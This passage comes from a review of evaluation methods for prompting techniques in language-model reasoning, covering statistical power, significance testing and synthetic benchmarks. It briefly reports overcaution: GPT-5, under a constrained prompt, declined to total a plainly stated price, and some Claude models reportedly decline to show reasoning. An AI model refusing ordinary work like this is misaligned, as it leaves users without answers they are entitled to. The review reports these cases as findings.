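| Constrained | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

The constrained prompt did best on the two older models but lost its lead on GPT-5, which Khan calls a "prompting inversion". The explanation is that its rules stop GPT-4o from adding assumptions but make GPT-5 read ordinary language too literally. In one problem, a birthday host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them will not come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o applied the reduction twice and got 9 bags instead of 12. In another, a stall sells lemonade for $2 a cup on Monday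 and "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 solved it with the step-by-step prompt, but with the constrained prompt it called the price ambiguous and refused to give a total.

The evidence for the older models is thin. The constrained prompt beat step-by-step prompting by two questions on GPT-4o-mini and four on GPT-4o. Khan describes four GPT-4o cases in detail, and in two of them both prompts led to the right answer. In a third, the task was to find the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 under a stated rule that does not fit those numbers. With the step-by-step prompt, the model followed the pattern in the differences between terms and answered 17, which Khan marked wrong because the rule gives 18.

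On GPT-5, the constrained prompt and the bare question each produced 1,238 correct answers, so the rules did no net harm. More surprisingly, "think step by step" produced 31 more correct answers on a model that reasons anyway. Scoring may account for part of this gain. Unlike the bare question, the step-by-step prompt asked for a clear final answer. The scoring program looked for a labelled or boxed answer and otherwise took the last number in the reply, which Khan notes would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40.

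It is also unclear which model Khan tested. The identifier given for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Khan set the temperature to 0, a parameter that OpenAI tells developers to remove when its GPT-6 models reason. If the model was answering with little or no reasoning, a gain from the step-by-step prompt would not be surprising. The step-by-step prompt changed accuracy by only about 3 points, up or down, for the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested.

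### Prompts and temperature

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, used a harder test and a model whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They ran xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 problems from AMO-Bench, a set of original problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It answered each problem once under every combination of two prompts, two reasoning modes and four temperatures, and they checked all 624 replies by hand. Automatic scoring had put overall accuracy at 22% to 24%, but the manual check put it at 29% to 32%.

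With reasoning on, the number of problems solved out of 39 was:

| Temperature | Question alone | "Solve this step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the bare question works best at moderate temperatures and chain-of-thought at the extremes. They suggest that telling a model to reason interferes with the reasoning it already does, except when high randomness makes extra structure useful. But the pattern across temperatures could easily be chance, because the largest gap is three problems and each prompt was run only once at each temperature. Over all four temperatures, the bare question led to 87 correct answers out of 156 and chain-of-thought to 85, a difference of about 1 percentage point.

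Their second finding, that reasoning helps more at high temperature, is based on similarly small numbers. They report that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. The score with reasoning barely changed, from 42 of 78 problems to 43, and the multiplier grew because the score without reasoning fell from seven to three.

Reasoning mode itself clearly helped. Grok-4.1 solved 23 of 312 attempts (7%) with reasoning off and 172 of 312 (55%) with it on, a gain of 48 points. The phrase lowered the solve rate by about 1 point.

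Advice to tune the temperature together with the prompt applies to fewer models than it once did. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature setting when reasoning.

### What developers advise

OpenAI's clearest advice against chain-of-thought prompting dates from the time of o3 and o4-mini. Its *Reasoning best practices* tells developers to avoid "think step by step" with reasoning models, because the phrase is unnecessary and can hinder them. It also recommends trying a prompt without solved examples first. OpenAI now files that guide under its legacy interfaces. Its prompting advice for GPT-6 covers other matters, such as when the model should ask for permission, how it should write and how much it should test its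 code.

OpenAI reverses its advice when reasoning is off. For GPT-5.4 at its "none" setting, it tells developers to encourage the model to "think" or outline its steps before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore still useful when developers turn reasoning off to save time or money.

Anthropic makes the same distinction and calls a request for written steps a fallback for when reasoning is off. With reasoning on, it says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by a person. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips*, an older page, suggests replacing a mathematics prompt that tells the model to identify the variables, set up the equation and solve for x with one that asks it to think in detail, consider several approaches and try another method if one fails. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* also recommends starting with general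 instructions that describe the desired outcome.

Some Claude models may decline a prompt that asks them to write their reasoning in the reply. A benchmark would count that refusal as a wrong answer, making chain-of-thought look harmful for a reason unrelated to how well the model reasons.

The developers have tested their models far more widely than outside researchers can, but their guides give recommendations without the supporting scores. Their advice has also discouraged independent tests. The physics Olympiad researchers tried only one prompt on o1-preview because OpenAI had said its reasoning models work best with straightforward prompts.

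### Principles first

Neither OpenAI's guide to reasoning models nor its guide to GPT-6 mentions asking for principles before a solution. Anthropic's preference for general instructions counts somewhat against step-back prompting, which tells the model how to begin. But Anthropic also says that worked examples influence a model's hidden reasoning, and it recommends presenting each one as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, a format close to that of the example in the original step-back prompt.

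The closest experiments on recent models do not answer this question. *PhysicsMind* tested its principles-first prompt on GPT-5 but compared it only with an answer-only prompt. Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 state the formula first, but GPT-5.2 has reasoning off by default, so their result may be for the model without reasoning.

A proper test would run the vanilla, chain-of-thought and step-back prompts on the same model at the same effort level, and record how many reasoning tokens each produced. Otherwise a gain from stating principles could come from longer reasoning, which a higher effort setting would also provide. Anthropic reports the token count with each reply, but users see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, so it is harder to find out whether the model was already naming the governing law without being prompted.

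Two-call step-back prompting also works differently with a model that reasons before answering. If the first call asks only for the principles behind the gas question, the model may solve the whole problem in its hidden reasoning before writing "PV = nRT". The second call would then repeat that work.

### How much room is left

A prompt can gain no more than the baseline leaves. On GSM8K, GPT-5 answered 94.0% of the bare questions correctly in Khan's test, so the largest possible gain was 6 points. High accuracy also makes losses more likely, because there are more right answers to spoil. If A is the baseline accuracy, h the share of wrong answers that a prompt repairs and d the share of right answers that it breaks, then

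gain = h(1 − A) − dA

If a model answers 50% of questions correctly without the prompt, the prompt leaves accuracy unchanged when the share of wrong answers it corrects (h) equals the share of right answers it makes wrong (d). At 90%, h must be nine times d to break even. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a model at 90% has about 20 wrong answers. A prompt that corrects a quarter of them gains about five correct answers, which it loses again if it also makes 3% of the other 178 wrong.

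In the original step-back experiments, PaLM-2L's baseline accuracy in physics was 66.4%. Step-back prompting corrected about 61% of the wrong answers but made about 18% of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of more than 8 points. At a baseline of 90%, the same rates would produce a loss of about 10 points. A stronger model would probably get fewer right answers wrong because of the prompt, but that rate would have to be far lower for the prompt to be worth using.

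High baselines only partly explain why prompts add so little to reasoning models. With reasoning on, Grok-4.1 missed more than 40% of the AMO-Bench problems, yet asking it to solve them step by step made almost no difference.

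## How many questions does a comparison of prompts need?

Detecting a 5-point difference between two prompts takes about 1,000 questions if their results differ as often as those of the vanilla and step-back prompts did in the original physics experiment. MMLU's high-school physics test has only 151 questions, and GPQA Diamond has 198.

### The error in a single score

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Suppose a model would answer a share p of all those questions correctly. Each question in the sample then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is the square root of the result:

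SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, p. When p is 70%, that margin is about ±16 percentage points with 30 questions, ±7 with 151 and ±2.5 with GSM8K's 1,319. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes independent questions, so it can understate the standard error when questions come in groups. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the true standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, was about three times what the formula gives. Science questions that share a diagram or come from one textbook chapter raise the same problem.

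### The spread between runs

Many papers report how much scores vary when the same model answers the same questions again. Zheng and colleagues ran each prompt five times and reported the standard deviation of the five accuracies, which was 0.8 points for PaLM-2L's vanilla physics score of 66.4%. The standard error for 151 questions is 3.8 points, which describes how far the score would move with 151 different physics questions. A reader who takes 0.8 as the margin of error will be far too confident in a 7-point lead.

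Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

Here x is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, which varies between questions, and σ² is the variance of its repeated answers to the same question. Rerunning the test shrinks only the σ² term. In the PaLM-2L example, that term is about 4% of the total variance (0.8² against 3.8²), so even unlimited reruns would barely narrow the interval.

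Reruns usually help a little more than that. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. Zhou concludes that two or three runs are enough to measure how much the answers vary, and that adding problems improves precision more.

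Repeating questions helps more when a model is often unsure. Miller considers a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The 25 answers per question that Meincke and colleagues collected on GPQA Diamond were therefore useful, but the resulting 4,950 answers are not independent. Under Miller's assumptions, treating them as independent would give an interval of ±1.4 points instead of the correct ±4.2.

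Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues used greedy decoding, and their standard deviations still reached 4.0 points. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which ran every configuration 30 times, also found that variation persists under greedy decoding. Even if a model gave the same answers on every run, its accuracy on new questions would be just as uncertain. A question it would get right half the time at a higher temperature becomes one it gets right always or never, so the variation is between questions instead of between runs.

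### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

When two prompts are tested on the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which prompt is better. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions that exactly one prompt gets right. Let b be the number that only the new prompt gets right and c the number that only the old prompt gets right. If the prompts are equally good, each of these b + c questions is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result, in either direction.

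In Zheng and colleagues' physics experiment, which had 151 questions, step-back prompting corrected 31 of PaLM-2L's answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. If it were equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09), which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of 32 to 17 would have been below it. The estimated gain in accuracy is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +17.6.

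The counts of 31 and 18 are inferred from rounded percentages, and they describe one model on one subject. They probably come from a single run, because the five-run averages differ by only 6.8 points, or about 10 questions. A split of 30 to 20, for example, would give p ≈ 0.2.

The chemistry result looks stronger. Step-back beat the vanilla prompt by 10.9 points, or about 22 of 203 questions. If the two prompts disagreed as often as they did in physics, step-back alone would be right on about 44 questions and the vanilla prompt alone on about 22, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is an estimate, because Zheng and colleagues did not publish the breakdown. Neither calculation compares step-back with chain-of-thought.

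### The six-question minimum

If the new prompt correctly answers five questions that the old prompt gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06. With six such wins, p ≈ 0.03, so six wins and no losses is the smallest result that is significant at the 5% level. On a 20-question test, that is a gap of 30 percentage points. If the new prompt gets one question wrong that the old prompt got right, it needs eight wins, a gap of 35 points.

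A lead of five questions or fewer can never be significant on this test, however many questions there are. That rules out several of the leads reported so far:

- GPT-4's lead in physics with step-back over chain-of-thought, which was two or three questions;
- the leads of the step-back version in *RAISE* for GPT-4o mini and Mistral on GPQA Diamond, which were three and four;
- Khan's constrained prompt over step-by-step prompting on the two older models, also two and four;
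- every difference between prompts in Salah and Muneer's table for Grok-4.1 with reasoning on, where the largest was three.

These differences could still be real, but tests of this size cannot show it.

### Planning the size of a test

A test should also be large enough to find a difference that exists. The convention is an 80% chance of a significant result when the true gain is δ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of questions, which for two prompts scored right or wrong comes to

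N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

where d is the share of questions on which exactly one prompt succeeds. In the step-back physics comparison, d was 49/151 ≈ 0.325. For a 5-point gain, N = 7.85 × 0.322/0.0025 ≈ 1,010. A 10-point gain needs about 250 questions and a 3-point gain about 2,800.

In Kotawala's example, comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% with moderately correlated answers takes 1,028 questions. Kotawala also found that, with three of five common calculators, users who apply the usual correction for paired data to the output get about half the right number.

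A comparison needs fewer questions when the two prompts rarely give different results. If a strong model scores 95% with both prompts, the results can differ on at most 10% of the questions, and about 310 questions would be enough to detect a 5-point gain. But a model at 95% has little room to improve that much, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 questions.

The table applies these calculations to tests researchers have used to compare prompts. The last column assumes the disagreement rate from the step-back physics comparison.

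| Test | Questions | 95% interval around a score of 70% | Six-question minimum | Gain found four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's sample for older models | 100 | ±9.0 points | 6.0 points | about 15 points |
| MMLU high-school physics | 151 | ±7.3 points | 4.0 points | about 13 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±6.4 points | 3.0 points | about 11 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | ±2.5 points | 0.5 points | about 4 points |

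Small tests also overestimate the gains they detect. If two prompts disagree on 49 of 151 questions, a lead must be at least 15 questions, or 9.9 points, to be significant. If a prompt's true gain is 5 points, any significant gain measured in such a test will be about twice that or more.

### Many prompts, models and tasks

Zheng and colleagues compared step-back with five other prompts on three models and two science subjects, for a total of 30 comparisons. If all the prompts were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

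Holm's correction for multiple comparisons starts by sorting the p-values. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), a small model scored 61.3% on 150 competition problems with chain-of-thought at temperature 0 and 55.7% at temperature 0.7. The interval for the difference, +0.4 to +11.1 points, excluded zero, but after Holm's correction for the seven methods tested in that setting, p was 0.20.

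Reporting only the best of several wordings causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tests 11 wordings on 151 questions, and all are exactly as good as the baseline. If any two prompts disagree as often as step-back and vanilla did, the highest-scoring wording will beat the baseline by about 5 points on average. This has happened in practice. The 2023 study that introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds phrases such as "This is very important to my career", reported a relative improvement of 115% on one set of tasks. The improvement fell to 4.42% when Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff averaged the results over all 11 phrases in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024).

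Testing on many tasks also helps, because small effects can show up in the combined data. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) ran eight prompts on ten multiple-choice tests with about 4,300 questions, including tests of physics and graduate-level science. On eight models without a reasoning budget, five prompts that ask for reasoning beat an answer-only prompt by 3.9 to 4.7 points but did not differ significantly from one another. Plan-and-Solve, which first asks the model to gather information and devise a plan, scored 52.9%, and ordinary chain-of-thought scored 52.7%. Preet and colleagues did not test step-back. On four models with reasoning enabled, no prompt that asks for reasoning differed from the answer-only prompt by more than 0.51 points.

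The p-values for the five gains, all below one in a million, are probably too small. They come from a test that counts each pairing of a model with a dataset as a separate observation, although the eight models answered the same questions. The finding that the five prompts perform similarly is easier to trust. If two prompts really differ by 0.8 points, confirming it would take more than 12,000 questions, even if their results differed on only 10% of the questions.

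### Different wordings of the same prompt

A result for one wording of a chain-of-thought prompt may not hold for another. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's physics score was 8.5 points higher with "Let's think step by step" than with the "Take a deep breath" wording. That gap is five times step-back's lead over the better-scoring wording. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, that small changes in the prompt or the scoring can produce very different results for the same model.

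Most researchers nevertheless test a single wording. Ariel and colleagues list 25 published claims about which models benefit most from a prompting method or similar strategy. Only two of the studies averaged over several wordings, and four do not state how many they used. Adding questions does not correct for this, because it makes the estimate for one wording more precise without showing how typical that wording is. When Ariel and colleagues averaged each model's gain over their 24 templates, the differences between models were almost entirely repeatable, with template noise accounting for at most 5% of the variation.

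### Matching the computation

A prompt that makes a model write more text may do better only because of the extra text. Self-consistency, the usual way to use more computation without a new idea, samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies*, a 2024 study of seven strategies, found that this baseline was often competitive when the strategies used similar amounts of computation.

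Mirzaei repeated that comparison with significance tests, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. With 16 samples instead of one, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.1% to 80.9%. Mirzaei then compared seven methods with self-consistency at the same number of generated tokens. The method did reliably better in none of the 36 comparisons and reliably worse in ten. Plan-and-Solve scored between 1.7 points below and 4.9 points above self-consistency, and the difference was not significant in any of its four settings. All of these tests were in mathematics, and none included step-back prompting.

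Step-back prompting uses two calls, but the number of tokens matters more than the number of calls. Two sampled answers are no better than one on average. If a model is right with probability p and ties are broken at random, the chance of a correct result is still p² + p(1 − p) = p. Voting begins to help with three samples. Step-back's first reply is usually a short list of principles, so with a non-reasoning model, step-back probably uses far fewer tokens than three chains of thought. With a reasoning model, both calls can include long hidden reasoning, and a fair comparison would be with chain-of-thought using several samples or a higher effort setting.

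The second call also processes the question again, along with the example and the principles. Mirzaei found that counting input tokens made one multi-call method look worse in every setting.

### An attempt to replicate published gains

*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025) tested whether published gains hold up in a slightly different setup. It covered six techniques: zero-shot chain-of-thought, EmotionPrompting, ExpertPrompting (giving the model an expert role), Re-Reading (repeating the question), Rephrase-and-Respond, and Sandbagging (describing the user as well or poorly educated). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three open-weight models (Llama 3, Vicuna and BLOOM). The questions came from CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, ScienceQA, NumGLUE (arithmetic) and cognitive reflection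 tests, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Almost none of the techniques made a statistically significant difference.

Their 2024 preprint gives detailed figures for five of the techniques on six models. They chose 150 questions per benchmark by hand, 750 in all, because they had found many faulty questions in the benchmarks. Only Re-Reading produced a significant overall gain, and only on the two Llama 3 models. Chain-of-thought changed accuracy by 0% on average (p = 0.8). Its largest gain, 8.7 points for Llama 3-70B on CommonsenseQA, was not significant, but the same model's 11.3-point loss on StrategyQA was significant.

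The average across models and benchmarks is stronger evidence than the result for a single model on one benchmark, which rests on only 150 questions. Six models answering 750 questions each give 4,500 answers per prompt, enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 2 points if the answers were independent. The reported statistics for Llama 3-70B also match an unpaired test, which ignores that both prompts were tested on the same questions and so usually misses more real differences than a paired test would.

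Chain-of-thought prompting also had little to add in this setup, because the baseline already let the models show their working. GPT-4o's baseline replies averaged 531 characters, compared with 931 when it was asked to reason step by step. The study therefore casts doubt on the value of adding that request to a plain question for these models, but it does not contradict the large gains that others measured against answer-only prompts.

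### A procedure for a fair three-way comparison

To compare vanilla, chain-of-thought and step-back prompting on science questions:

1. Decide in advance which comparison matters most (usually step-back against chain-of-thought) and what size of gain would be useful. Run a pilot of about 100 questions to estimate how often the prompts disagree, and calculate N from that. At a disagreement rate of 32%, a 5-point gain needs about 1,000 questions for one comparison and about 1,350 if all three pairs count.
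2. Write several wordings of each prompt before seeing any results. Put the same worked examples in the chain-of-thought and step-back prompts, or leave them out of both. Add an answer-only prompt if the aim is to measure the value of written steps.
3. Fix the model version, reasoning effort and token limit. Alternate the prompts during the run, so that an unannounced model update affects all of them.
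4. Collect two or three replies to each question with each prompt, and save the full text and token counts. Read a sample to check that the models followed the instructions. In Mirzaei's study, the smallest model judged all its answers correct, so a method that depended on retrying never retried.
5. Score every reply with the same rule, and check by hand a sample that includes replies the program could not read.
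6. For each pair of prompts, count the questions that only one prompt got right and apply McNemar's test. If the scores are averages over several replies or wordings, calculate the difference for each question and use the standard error of those differences. Treat related questions as a group.
7. Apply Holm's correction to the three comparisons, and report each gain with its interval, including the ones that are not significant.
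8. Sample several chain-of-thought answers at the same token cost as step-back, take the most common one, and check whether step-back still leads.

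## What can a small synthetic benchmark show?

Comparing two prompts can take 1,000 questions, and having experts write good science questions is slow and costs money. So researchers often generate questions with a template, a program or another model. A test built this way is called a synthetic benchmark.

One advantage of a synthetic benchmark is that its answers are known. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, a program draws physically possible values, calculates every quantity from the governing equations, and writes both the question and its solution. The evaluator therefore knows each intermediate value and can find the step where a model went wrong. A generator can also change one feature of a question, such as the number of steps, and keep the rest the same. The questions are also new, whereas GSM8K's public questions may have been in a model's training data.

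### Building an inference item

A structured inference item gives some facts and rules and asks what follows from them. Here is an invented example about minerals:

- Facts: Sample K is grey. Sample K is magnetic.
- Rules: If a sample is grey and magnetic, it contains torvium. If a sample contains torvium, it softens when heated. If a sample softens when heated, it cracks on cooling.
- Query: Sample K cracks on cooling. Is this true, false or undetermined?

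The answer is "true" and takes three steps to reach. K contains torvium, so it softens, so it cracks. We can add a fourth step by replacing the fact that K is magnetic with the fact that it attracts iron filings, and adding the rule that samples which attract iron filings are magnetic. Repeating this produces a chain of any length. If the query is "K does not crack", the answer is "false". If we delete the fact that K is magnetic, the answer becomes "undetermined", because we can't tell whether K contains torvium.

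Distractors make the item longer without changing the answer. For example, "Sample M is grey" applies the same property to a different object. Another distractor combines the fact that K came from a riverbed with the rule that riverbed samples are smooth, which starts a valid chain of reasoning that leads away from the query.

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) generated items like this with a method called ProverQA for a study of how well language models handle deduction. The program builds a proof backwards from the conclusion, and a logic solver confirms the answer. A language model then turns the formulas into sentences about, say, bakers or gardeners.

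### Chain-of-thought against a solver

Wang and colleagues compared two methods. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasoned in words and chose an answer. In the other, the model translated the problem into formal logic and a solver worked out the answer, much as in Sprague and colleagues' experiments. Each method had one attempt, and a translation the solver could not read counted as a random guess.

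On three public logic tests, four leading models of 2025 scored between 96% and 100% with either method, so the tests could hardly separate them. The generated items could separate them because they went up to 17 steps, with 300 items at each of five levels. The last two columns of the table leave out items whose correct answer is "undetermined".

| Steps needed | Chain-of-thought, all items | Solver, all items | Chain-of-thought, true or false items | Solver, true or false items |
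|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67.2% | 74.7% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36.5% | 57.5% |

Chain-of-thought retained 62.2% of its accuracy from the shortest chains to the longest, and the solver retained 76.7%. Both figures overstate how well the methods handle longer chains, because a model that loses track of a proof is likely to answer "undetermined", which is the right answer to about 40% of the items. Chain-of-thought got 94% of those items right even at 14 to 17 steps. On the items that have a proof or a disproof, it retained only 39% of its accuracy, and the solver retained 61%.

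The decline fits an accumulation of errors. If a model must get every step right, the fourth column implies a success rate of about 94% to 96% per step at every level. Wang and colleagues had four models classify 169 wrong GPT-5 answers, and 76% were classified as mistakes in inference. In a few of the others, mostly on the longest chains, GPT-5 wrote no usable reasoning.

The solver's lead is probably an upper bound, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because the generator and the solver use the same kind of logic. The experiment also has no vanilla condition, so it doesn't measure how a chain-of-thought prompt compares with a vanilla one.

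### Changing the names and numbers

Another way to generate questions is to vary existing ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and produced 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, usually with eight worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. Of these models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than on a typical set of variants.

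Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Two models subtracted those five from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training rather than reasoning formally.

Later work weakened each part of that case. First, the new numbers were often larger. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* examines a template that draws totals between 100 and 500, although the original problem had 62 toys. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the estimated chance of getting the three sums right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that included the original values. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's entire loss on the variants, 5.9 points.

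*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and treated variants of the same template as related. Only eight models showed a significant change, even without a correction for testing 20 models. Five of those eight showed no significant change under any of four rewritten prompts, two of which had the model write Python code. A non-significant drop may still be real, but these results do not support a general claim about how language models reason.

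The accuracy drop blamed on irrelevant details turned out to be a problem with the questions. Apple did not release the dataset from Mirzadeh and colleagues' 2024 study, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new distracting clauses for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026). GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. A typical rejected clause gave last month's sale price beside the current one. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024, but with the 117, GPT-4o and two Claude models lost at most 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sample of 117 is small, and a model chose it, but GPT-4o was one of the models that failed in the original study.

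Testing on random variants can also make models look more robust than they are. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched templates in mathematics, finance and engineering for the variants on which a model's reply differed most from its usual correct solutions. Accuracy fell up to five times as much on those variants as on randomly drawn ones. A model's score on a template therefore depends on how the researcher samples from it.

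### Prompting for a particular strategy

Synthetic puzzles have given a clear answer on whether it helps to tell a model how to approach a problem, a question close to step-back prompting. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for four strategies that people use in logic, such as making a supposition and tracing its consequences, or building a chain of statements. It used 2,400 puzzles about truth-tellers and liars (TruthQuest) and 1,000 about matching people and pets to houses (ZebraLogic).

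| Condition | TruthQuest, Phi-4 | TruthQuest, R1-Distill-7B | ZebraLogic, Phi-4 | ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy named | 47.2% | 63.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Four strategy prompts, lowest to highest | 45.1–49.0% | 61.4–63.0% | 25.1–27.0% | 31.0–32.0% |
| Majority vote across strategies | 54.9% | 68.4% | 27.9% | 32.0% |
| At least one strategy right | 82.9% | 90.1% | 37.7% | 36.4% |

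The prompts changed how the models reasoned but hardly changed their accuracy. Phi-4 built reasoning chains in 61% of its replies when told to and in 12% when not.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the gain available to a model that could pick the best strategy for each puzzle, which they read from the last row as up to 40 points. They drew replies at random, so four attempts with one prompt would also solve more puzzles at least once than a single attempt would. If each attempt succeeded independently 47% of the time, at least one of four would succeed 92% of the time. Without a control that samples the same prompt four times, the row cannot show that different puzzles need different strategies.

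### The missing three-way study

No published study seems to compare vanilla, chain-of-thought and step-back prompts on a small synthetic set of science questions. The nearest is *CogBench* (2024), which adapts psychology experiments for language models and includes chain-of-thought and step-back prompts as well as a baseline. Each instruction goes at the end of the question. The step-back instruction is to "abstract the key concepts and principles" and then reason with them in a single reply.

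The comparison covers two behaviours. Posterior accuracy is how closely a model's probability estimates match what the evidence supports. Model-basedness is how much its choices rely on knowledge of which action leads where, rather than on repeating whatever was last rewarded. The results fit the idea that writing out steps helps a model calculate and stepping back helps it represent the structure of a problem.

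That is a reason to expect different prompts to suit different inference tasks, but it is weak evidence about science questions. Neither task depends on a named law, and model-basedness describes how choices are made more than how often they are correct. The models are also older than those that reason by default.

### Threats to validity

The mineral item contains every rule it needs, so step-back prompting has nothing to retrieve. If the prompt asks for the principles behind the item, the model can only repeat the rules or bring in real chemistry, which may mislead it. Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar error on one of the public logic tests when it worked out that a character called Bob was green and concluded that he was not white, although no premise made colours exclusive. A tie between step-back and chain-of-thought on items like these would not show how the two compare when a physics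 question leaves out the law. Items that require a real law avoid this problem, but the model must then rely on its training, and the questions are no longer entirely new to it.

Easy items leave too little room for a significant gain. If a vanilla prompt solves 46 of 50, another prompt can gain at most four questions, and significance requires six. Making the items' reasoning chains longer solves this, but a researcher who picks the length after seeing where a favoured prompt wins biases the test toward that prompt. Reporting results for every length, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this bias.

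Templates also inflate the apparent size of a test. Suppose 50 items come from five templates, ten from each. If ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template, and m the number of items per template, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.5, that is 50/5.5, or about nine. If a prompt always helps or always hurts a whole template, ρ is 1 and the set is worth five. In *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026), the 247 generated physics questions were variants of only 13 originals. *ABench-Physics* (2025) deals with the problem through its scoring, and gives credit for a varied problem only if the model solves every variation.

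Language models make errors when they write or grade questions. Of those 247 physics questions, 11% were underspecified or could not be solved as written. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) generates questions about simulated scientific data, but three of the five models it evaluates also rephrased the questions, and one of those three also generated the data. A model may find its own phrasing easier to read, or share a misreading with the model that wrote the question. Adding a second model as a check does not settle which items are sound, because the two can disagree. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, one auditor kept 12% of the distracting clauses and the other kept 36%, with poor agreement (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

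Wang and colleagues filtered their items with a language model, discarding any on which its answer differed from the solver's. This removes bad translations, but also sound items that were merely too hard for that model, so the remaining set is easier than it should be. There is some evidence that wording has little effect on scores. When researchers paraphrased 275 *EngTrace* problems, the scores of nine of the eleven models changed by at most 0.05.

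Wrong answer keys are common even in tests that people wrote. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that any model missed. About 5% of the GSM8K questions were faulty. For example, one problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. The true share may be higher, because the method misses faulty questions on which all the models agree with the key.

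A solver can ensure that a synthetic benchmark's answer keys follow from its formulas, but not that the English text matches those formulas. In one item from Wang and colleagues, the query is that Teresa is mournful, creates a memorial garden and helps the community heal. The key, "undetermined", is right because no premise settles whether Teresa creates such a garden. GPT-5 answered "true" after inventing a premise that she does. But the premises also never use the word "mournful" and imply only that Teresa expresses sorrow. If the query had included only its first claim, the right answer would have depended on whether "mournful" and "expresses sorrow" mean the same thing.

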